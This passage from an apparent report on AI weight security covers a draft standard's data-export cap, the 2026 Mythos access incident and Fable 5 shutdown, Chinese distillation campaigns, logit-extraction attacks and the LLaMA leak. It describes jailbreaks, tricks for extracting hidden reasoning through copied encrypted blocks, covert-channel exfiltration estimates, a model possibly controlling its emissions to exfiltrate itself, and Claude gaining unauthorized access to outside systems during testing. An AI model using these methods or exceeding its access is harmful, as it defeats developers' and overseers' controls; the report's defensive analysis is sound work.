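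A second way around the cap is to carry the weights out of the building. The draft requires people to move large files between sites on encrypted physical media because sending them under the cap would take too long. A drive that fits in a pocket can hold 2 TB, which would take 200 days to send under the cap. Encryption protects a lost or stolen drive only while the key stays secret, and the cap does not protect the key. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that sending a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter over a covert link of 5 kilobits per second would take over three years. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about a twentieth of a second.

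Dishonest custodians are the most serious case. A custodian and a second approver can authorize a copy onto a drive without defeating the network isolation, the signed-code rule or the cap, and guards may mistake it for a regular transfer between sites. Two people with access to the boundary hardware might also be able to replace it or connect a cable around it. Logs and exit searches could catch them, but only if other people carry out the searches and check the logs in time.

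An attacker can also steal different parts of the weights from several copies at once. If three Weight Enclaves hold the same model and each allows 10 GB a day, a thief inside all three can take a third of the 2 TB file from each and finish in 67 days instead of 200. Breaking into three isolated enclaves is much harder than breaking into one, unless they all run the same flawed software. A lab that operates several copies should add up their limits when it calculates how long a theft would take.

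The cap also has to cover every route out. IAPS lists three kinds: the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, and covert channels. A strict limit on the main network achieves little if the management network has no limit. For covert channels, the draft calls for racks that weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The Task Force worries that spies could pick up these signals with antennas, and that an advanced AI model might control its machine's emissions to send messages.

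This version of the standard has no measures specifically against AI models that try to steal their own weights, though the Task Force expects later versions to include some. The cap on outgoing data still applies to data sent by a model, as it does to data sent by a hacker.

The disconnected network and the Red Zones do much more than the cap on outgoing data to protect against the theft of algorithms and research ideas, such as those in Linwei Ding's PDFs.

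### What the Task Force has not solved

The Task Force doubts that a private company can vet its staff well enough. The Task Force's background form imitates the US government's security clearance form, but a company may use only sources that are lawfully open to it, so it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with a foreign spy service. State laws, including those of California and Illinois, may also restrict how closely a company can monitor employees. The Task Force hasn't yet decided how to screen people who aren't US citizens.

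Nevo wants federal agencies to develop screening for AI staff with sensitive access. This may need changes to employment law, and he sees the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, go further and argue that the federal government must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to them as a business decision. The case for government help is strong for custodians, because the draft assumes an attacker with years to recruit or plant someone, and two recruits may be enough. The case is weaker for the many researchers who only send queries, and a lab that vetted all of them to the same standard would lose much of its foreign talent.

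For buildings, the draft has a company's own security chief or site manager certify that its Red Zones meet the standard. The Task Force asks whether self-certification gives any real assurance compared with government inspection, since a security chief is under some pressure to approve a building that their employer has just spent a lot of money on.

Training a model across several sites may be impossible under these rules. In ordinary training, the sites have to exchange updates many times, and each exchange can be about as large as the model itself. At 10 GB a day, one 2 TB exchange would take 200 days. The draft offers one speculative alternative, in which the sites work separately and synchronize once a day by physical delivery. Each delivery would take weights or updates out of the building and create another opportunity for theft.

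The Task Force might relax this rule if it became convinced that encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by the strongest states, but it isn't yet sure they can, even with several encryption devices in a row. If the rule stays, a lab would have to fit each training run into a single site, which limits the size of the model or requires a much larger site.

Suitable chips don't exist yet either. The draft requires AI chips that keep the host machine out of their memory without relying on the host's processor, accept only signed code and resist physical tampering. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on an enclave in the host's processor for memory isolation and code checks, and chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC removes the need to trust the host's processor, but it isn't a product labs can order in bulk.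 Manufacturers have to build in such features before they finalize a chip, so a lab that wants them in 2029 has to negotiate years earlier. The Task Force lists whether they will be available in time as an open question.

Official work has begun on a more modest scale. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from July, examines threats and security gaps in AI data centers and gives basic recommendations.

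Some of these problems disappear if a facility only runs finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 buildings for this purpose, with hardware links that carry data in only one direction. RAND believes they can be built today with proven technology. In 2025, Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both defend frontier systems against the most capable states and make full use of them. The two views are compatible because RAND's buildings considerably restrict use, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

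An inference-only building also can't protect a model before it arrives. The lab has to train the model elsewhere, where a thief could copy it without breaking into the secure building.

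## Cutting off a hosted model: Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Most people who use a frontier model have inference-only access to a hosted model, which runs on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partners. Two events at Anthropic in 2026 show how much a developer can achieve by canceling that access. In April, outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's account. In June, a government order led Anthropic to switch off two newer models for every customer.

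### The contractor's account

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. The company considered the model too good at finding software flaws for general release, so it offered access only to selected organizations that would use the model for defense, under a program called Project Glasswing. Early members included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia.

On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. This evidence supports the claim that the group had access fairly well, but many of the details depend on the unnamed person.

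A member of the forum worked for an outside company that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly used this person's access and located the new model with the help of information leaked from another company. The Insider's *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели* reports that Raluca Saceanu, who heads the security company SmartTech, told the BBC this was most likely a misuse of access rather than a classic hack. Anthropic's careful choice of Glasswing members did not prevent it because the group came in through a supplier's account.

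The members used the model regularly but apparently did little with it. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions simple websites they built as tests. A hacker with the same login might have used the model to find vulnerabilities in software of their choice. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*. Anthropic's safeguards might have stopped a hacker from doing the same, but nobody has published which safeguards applied to the contractor's account.

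Nothing public shows that Anthropic noticed the group before Bloomberg did. The company confirmed on April 22 that it was investigating, and the next day Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. None of the press accounts gives a date when Anthropic cut off the group. A provider's logs help only if someone notices the unusual account, and website-building requests from an account authorized to test the model don't look unusual.

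There is no evidence that the group reached the weights. Anthropic had found no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic, which had the most to lose, made that statement early in the investigation and didn't mention weights. But the reports describe people sending queries, and a login for queries gives access to the weights only if some other barrier fails. The unnamed person also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. If true, the incident involved more models, but still only through queries.

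David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 or so partner companies probably had access. Even if 2,000 people had logins and each independently had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing theirs, the chance that at least one would is about 86 percent. Lindner also thought that China must already have gotten in, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the forum had done it.

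The four questions show how much less the contractor's login was worth than the weights would have been.

| Question | A stolen login | A readable copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker get? | Answers, subject to the provider's filters, logs and rate limits | The model, free of all three |
| What else must fail before a readable copy exists? | The barrier between the query interface and the servers behind it | Nothing |
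| Can the provider revoke it? | Yes, by canceling the login | No |
| What does the attacker keep? | Saved answers, and the results of acting on them | The model |

The value of a stolen login also depends on whose it is. Anthropic's next two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5 has strong filters and is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. A thief who wants help with hacking would much rather have a Mythos 5 login.

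### The order of June 12

Anthropic released both models on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, it received a US Commerce Department directive to suspend access to them for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees who are foreign nationals. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it would disable both models for all customers. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* reports that the company said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

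The directive cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards through prompting. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that this was no reason to withdraw the model. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed the company. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported his allegation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix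 it. Semafor also reported a rumor, from one unnamed person, that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. It couldn't establish which group or how the group gained access.

The comparison with other models comes from Anthropic, but it has some outside support. More than 100 security experts wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, switching off Fable 5 did little to limit what attackers could do.

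Officials still had reasons to be nervous. On June 11, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours during testing, citing the head of the National Security Agency. An official later confirmed that the model had found vulnerabilities in such systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). An official who had heard this and then learned of a way around the safeguards on a closely related public model could reasonably want that model offline for a weekend. Keeping it offline for 18 days is harder to justify if ordinary models could do the same things.

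### Why everyone lost access

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

An online service can estimate where a user is from their internet connection, but location is a poor guide to nationality. Blocking connections from abroad would have cut off traveling Americans and left the models available to foreign nationals living in the United States. Business customers are even harder to screen, because a company's software may send queries on behalf of thousands of employees or users whose names the provider never sees. Anthropic could have asked every user for a passport, but not within 90 minutes, because by its own account the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

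A provider can cut off access in several ways, and the more precise ones take more information.

| What the provider switches off | Who is affected | What the provider needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| One login | Whoever uses it | Which login an intruder is using |
| One organization | Its staff and software | Which organization to exclude |
| All users of certain nationalities | Those users | Every user's nationality |
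| One type of request | Anyone who makes it, plus some harmless requests that resemble it | What the misuse looks like |
| The whole model | Everyone | Nothing about its users |

Anthropic had the information it needed for the last option but not for the third. It was in a better position with Mythos Preview, which by then was available to about 200 organizations, few enough to review one at a time. The directive did not explicitly mention this older model, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept their access, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, learned that its invitation was no longer valid. Anthropic didn't explain how it decided.

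Limiting a model to a short list of users is much easier before release than afterwards. In June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). OpenAI didn't have to take the model away from anyone, but it objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

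### How service resumed

On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on July 1. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

By then Anthropic had trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic reports that in over 99 percent of cases it stops the technique Amazon found. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

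Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The government had ordered Anthropic to exclude people based on nationality but settled for blocking a type of request. Anthropic could block such requests for all customers at once because their queries pass through servers where it can add a filter.

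### What the shutdown cost legitimate users

People using the models for defense probably lost the most. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported spreading frustration among technology and security companies and cited a warning that the halt would cut short an early period of security testing. The experts who wrote to the government said it was dangerous to remove the best defensive tools without a good reason while adversaries were advancing quickly.

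The argument that a cutoff hurts defenders more than attackers is strongest if attackers have alternatives. A criminal who loses Fable 5 can switch to another model without anyone's approval, while a bank that has built its security checks around Fable 5 may have to test a replacement first. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so few customers were left without a model, but the replacement was weaker.

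Shutting down a whole model is still a sensible first response when a provider knows that someone is doing serious harm but can't tell who. It is quick, needs no information about users, and can be reversed if the alarm is false. But because a shutdown is so easy to order, a government may also order one on weak evidence and disrupt customers' work. Providers could reduce that disruption by checking customers' identities before giving them the most capable models. The checks would take time and reduce users' privacy somewhat, and they wouldn't have stopped the April group, which used the account of a contractor Anthropic had already approved.

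### What canceling access cannot undo

Canceling a login prevents new queries, but an attacker may have saved the old answers and can use them to train another model.

Rate limits restrict how many answers an attacker can collect, but the number hardly matters for hacking. If the April group had run one AI agent continuously at 50 tokens a second for the 14 days before Bloomberg's report, it would have collected about 240 MB of text, roughly 1/8,000 the size of a 2 TB weights file. But a page is often enough to describe a serious software flaw. At one page each, the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities would fit in less than 1 MB.

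A vulnerability stays useful until someone fixes it. Mozilla patched the ones it found, but an attacker would keep theirs secret and could go on using them for months after losing access to the model that found them.

Models also act on other computers. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*, 2026). Turning off a model after such an intrusion prevents the next one, but the affected organizations still have to find out what it did and repair any damage.

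A provider can limit some of this harm by keeping logs of an intruder's queries, which can show what software the intruder was examining so that the provider can warn its makers. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly for such investigations. That would have covered the full two weeks of the April incident, but only the last 30 days of an intrusion as long as Linwei Ding's uploads from Google.

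Many companies don't want a provider to keep any of their data. In September, Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). This protects customers' secrets better, but the monitoring presumably has to catch misuse as it happens, because investigators can't review queries that weren't stored.

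### Why the order could not have recalled a copy

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic could cut off access through its own servers and its partners' services. If a thief had copied Fable 5's weights in readable form on June 11, the shutdown the next day would have cut off every paying customer, but the thief could have kept running the copy.

A stolen copy wouldn't have received the later repairs either, because the improved classifier is a separate program that Anthropic runs alongside the model. A thief who takes only the weights doesn't get the classifier and has no reason to build one.

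To recall the stolen copy, the authorities would have to find the thief, who may live in a country that ignores American orders. They would then have to find every machine and backup drive that holds the file, including those of anyone the thief had sent it to. Even a thief who agreed to delete everything couldn't prove that no other copy existed.

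## Copying a model's abilities through its answers: the distillation campaigns

After a lab cancels an account, the user still has any answers they saved from its model. In 2026, American labs accused Chinese competitors of collecting millions of such answers to train their own models.

In distillation, a strong model, the teacher, answers a large set of questions, and a second model, the student, trains on the questions and answers. The student predicts each answer one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make the token the teacher wrote more likely. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions much as the teacher would. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

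A teacher model can also write practice tasks, or grade the student's attempts so that further training rewards the better ones. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February letter in which OpenAI told Congress that Chinese companies had moved beyond copying a model's reasoning to pipelines that combined generated training data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences.

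The distiller sends prompts and receives answers like any other customer. This doesn't require access to the weights, so the encryption, enclaves and approval rules around them don't prevent it. A limit on outbound data doesn't help much either, because the service is supposed to send out answers. The largest campaign disclosed in 2026 involved 151 million exchanges. If each produced 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the distiller collected about 600 GB of text, more than the size of a trillion-parameter model's 4-bit weights.

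A distiller must start with a student model that is already capable, and needs the chips to train it further. In the compression experiment by Brown and colleagues, a model with random weights did no better than guessing after a billion tokens of training.

### A copy, a fragment or an imitation

People use "model theft" for results that leave the attacker with very different things.

| What the attacker obtains | How | Relation to the original |
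|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the weights | Copying the file from a system that holds it | The same model, with all its abilities |
| A small part of the weights | Special queries, followed by algebra | A fragment that can't answer questions by itself |
| A student model | Training on the original's answers | Different weights, with some of the same abilities |

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fidelity, where the stolen model gives the same output as the original for every input, from accuracy, where it performs as well as the original on some kind of task. Distillation aims for accuracy, while a copy of the weights file has perfect fidelity.

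Their own attack recovered a fragment with high fidelity. The last step of a language model turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

scores = W × internal list

W is a table of weights with *l* rows and *h* columns. In one version of Meta's LLaMA model, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 4,096. Each list of scores is therefore 32,000 numbers long, but it is always a mixture of the same 4,096 columns. Once an attacker has collected 4,096 score lists for random prompts, every new list is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can learn *h*, the width of the model, by counting the lists collected before this happens. More algebra on the same lists yields W itself, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

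No commercial service showed customers the full list of scores. But some gave the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the score of any token. The researchers could work out the whole list by raising the scores of different tokens in turn.

Researchers recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and learned that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the extraction in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

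The final layer is a small part of a model. It contains about 131 million of the 7 billion parameters in the LLaMA model above, or 2 percent, and about 0.4 percent of the parameters in the 65-billion-parameter version. Older methods could reconstruct some very small networks completely from their outputs, but Carlini and colleagues explain that none scales to a commercial language model. Such a model is much larger, takes words instead of freely adjustable numbers as input, and returns its outputs with limited precision. The distillation campaigns of 2026 tried to imitate models rather than reconstruct them.

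### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

The first accusations of 2026 came in February. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models, and that accounts associated with them had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions (The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*). Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model (The Decoder, *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*). On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named seven companies and gave much larger numbers.

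| Company and its models | When | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; graded answers; inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
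| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Cleaner training data from coding sessions |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning; cleaning and grading of training data |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning |

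The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total. The two totals cover different periods, and better detection may explain part of the increase, but the bans in February did not end the practice. Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean material it had already collected.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs mostly reached it through proxy services known as "transfer stations". These services run large numbers of accounts under false identities or with stolen payment cards and API keys (the passwords that software uses to call a model). One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

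Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek also got realistic questions from their own customers. It says both companies passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. One such request, from a DeepSeek customer, contained live login details for a Russian government database.

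### The attack on hidden reasoning

Many models write long working notes before they answer. These notes are especially valuable to a distiller because they contain the steps that lead to the answer, which for a math problem may be a single number. Providers therefore hide the notes or show only a summary.

Alibaba tried to get around this with a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning as part of the visible answer. Another lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Claude's protections blocked most of them, and the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

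A cleverer method exploited how providers store the notes. OpenAI encrypts them and gives the encrypted block to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to keep it. Attackers copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write out the block's contents. They didn't need to obtain the key because OpenAI's servers had it and decrypted the block.

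*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed the distillation activity on July 1. OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and there were 15,000 suspicious users by the time it shut the campaign down on July 28. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but wasn't sure that all of it was related. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that OpenAI gave no success rate.

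Outside researchers have independently confirmed that the technique works. In early July, they gave encrypted reasoning from the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to weaker models from the same companies, which wrote it out in plain text. The attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek had used a similar method against Claude.

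### Conversation logs for sale

A lab can also obtain a model's answers without querying the model itself. Some proxy services save their customers' conversations and sell them, often without telling the customers. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from data vendors, according to Anthropic's September account. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect conversations.

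Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that buying conversation logs from a reseller is much harder to stop than direct querying, because the conversations come from legitimate users. Their questions are genuine and varied, and the buyer has no account to cancel. If the provider finds the reseller, it can cut off the supply of new logs, but the old ones remain for sale.

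### How good the evidence is

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same actors. The metadata of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity was consistent with its published product plans. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, which came in the middle of the campaign.

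If Anthropic describes this evidence accurately, the evidence strongly supports its claim that the companies were behind the queries, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records. OpenAI published no technical evidence for its accusation against Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Anthropic also has a political interest in the accusations, since it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them.

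The US government backed the companies in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

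Their claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 also needs more explanation. Fable 5 was available for only three days in June, and again from July 1. Moonshot was already denying in July that K3 was a product of distillation. Moonshot therefore had time for some late fine-tuning on Fable 5's answers, but not to use them in much of K3's training.

Moonshot's denial is the most direct reply from an accused company. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. On September 9, China's Commerce Ministry said the American accusations had no factual or legal grounds and called distillation a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the accusations to "contain" its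 developers.

The ministry is right about the technique. The South China Morning Post reported that the American company Thinking Machines used other companies' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data. Critics also point out that American labs trained on other people's writing without permission. None of this rebuts the accusation that Chinese labs used stolen API keys and fake accounts.

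### How much of the teacher's ability transfers

Showing that a company sent millions of queries is easier than showing what its model gained from the answers. In Anthropic's research, distillation produced "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Anthropic gives no scores, doesn't name the student model and doesn't say how many exchanges it used. A convincing test would be to train two copies of the same student model, one on the teacher's answers and one on an equal amount of other good data, and compare the results. Without a test like this, nobody outside Alibaba can say how much of Qwen's recent improvement came from Claude.

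An older experiment shows that imitation can work very well for a narrow task. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), researchers trained models to mimic OpenAI's and Cohere's embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find similar texts. The copies were accurate and made at low cost, and one model that learned from both companies' models had promising results. But an embedding model does only one job and its full output goes to the customer, so the method may not work as well on general-purpose models, which do thousands of jobs and whose reasoning is largely hidden.

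The harvested answers are also a small part of a modern language model's training data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 151 billion tokens, around 2 percent of the text used to train even the small Qwen2-1.5B model. Most of the student model's knowledge must therefore come from other data. The harvested tokens could still matter far more than their share suggests, because they show how a strong model works through hard problems.

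In an April memo, White House official Michael Kratsios wrote only that distilled products can "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reported. A distilled model may match the original on the tests its makers trained it for but fall behind on other work. The gap between Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier doesn't show how much of the Chinese models' progress came from distillation.

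More worryingly for safety, Anthropic says it found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no numbers. Zhipu's behavior suggests that the subject of the exchanges still matters. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable 5, but the model's filters hindered this, and Zhipu eventually switched to models with weaker safeguards. It would have had little reason to switch if answers on other subjects worked just as well.

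The teacher's safeguards probably don't transfer reliably to the student model. The filters around Claude are separate programs, and training data made up mainly of answers about coding will contain few examples of Claude refusing a dangerous request.

### Defenses and their cost to ordinary users

| Defense | Effect on a distiller | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Account and identity checks | Make fake accounts harder to create | Delay and less privacy |
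| Rate limits | Force the distiller to use more accounts | Interruptions for heavy users, especially those running AI agents |
| Hidden reasoning | Makes each transcript less useful for training | Answers are harder to check and software is harder to debug |
| Detection across accounts | Can expose a whole campaign | More monitoring, and some mistaken bans |
| Deliberately altered answers | Spoil the training data | Worse answers for anyone wrongly suspected |

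Rate limits are a weak defense against campaigns that spread their requests over many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A limit of 100 a day would have hampered that campaign, but it would also have stopped many customers' coding agents. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six per account per day. The users OpenAI caught in July sent about four suspicious prompts each over two days, and no usable service could set its limits that low.

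Identity checks target fake accounts. Anthropic asks for verification only when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, so most customers never face it. The checks are less effective against API keys stolen from real companies, because those keys belong to approved accounts, and they don't stop a lab from using logs it has bought.

Providers detect distillation by looking for patterns across accounts. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts look suspicious. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them so it can ban them together. A large company whose staff all use the same prompt template could produce a similar pattern, so a provider needs other evidence before it bans anyone. Even correct bans may not stop a campaign. When Anthropic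 banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

Hidden reasoning is the only one of these defenses that also reduces the value of resold logs, because a reseller can save only what the user received. It has to withstand tricks like the copied encrypted blocks, so Anthropic now stops new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before Claude's reasoning. This restriction also blocks developers who have an honest reason to edit that history, and hiding the reasoning removes one way for users to see why the model gave a particular answer.

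The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could be effective, but it is the hardest measure to justify to ordinary customers, because a customer wrongly suspected of distillation could get subtly faulty code and never find out why. Customers who hit a rate limit or lose an account at least know it and can complain. The agencies say that Chinese labs already test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures, so distillers may notice the altered answers before honest customers do.

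## Weight files that leaked: LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral in 2024

The people who downloaded Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, or an unreleased Mistral model in January 2024, got the model itself rather than the imitation that distillation produces. Meta and Mistral had already given readable weights to outsiders, and the files spread from there. Neither leak seems to have involved breaking into the developer's servers.

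### LLaMA reached 4chan in a week

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, as a family of four language models with about 7 to 65 billion parameters. It published the code for running them but released the weights only to individually approved applicants from academia, government, civil society, and industry research. The license allowed only noncommercial research, which Meta said would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

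On March 3, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of LLaMA's weights. A torrent needs no central server, because everyone who downloads the file can pass pieces of it to others. 4chan users soon claimed to be running the model on their own machines. Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

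Meta then tried to get copies removed from ordinary websites. On March 6 it asked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, to take some down. In *Legal issue(s)*, a staff member, osanseviero, asked Meta and the person who had posted the files to explain themselves in public. Hugging Face complied with Meta's request. Two weeks later Meta sent a notice to GitHub, where programmers share code. GitHub's public record of Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) shows that GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, made up of the one Meta had named and other users' copies of it.

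That number makes the takedown look more effective than it was. The torrent was already 17 days old, and the repository Meta named contained a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Removing the repository made LLaMA harder to find but probably didn't delete any weights.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They criticized Meta for releasing the model "despite the realistic potential for broad distribution, even if unauthorized", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), from Hawley's office. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes their prediction that spammers and cybercriminals might adopt LLaMA. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, with weights that anyone could download and use for many commercial purposes, so few people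 still had much reason to want the leaked model.

### Mistral's model came from a customer's employee

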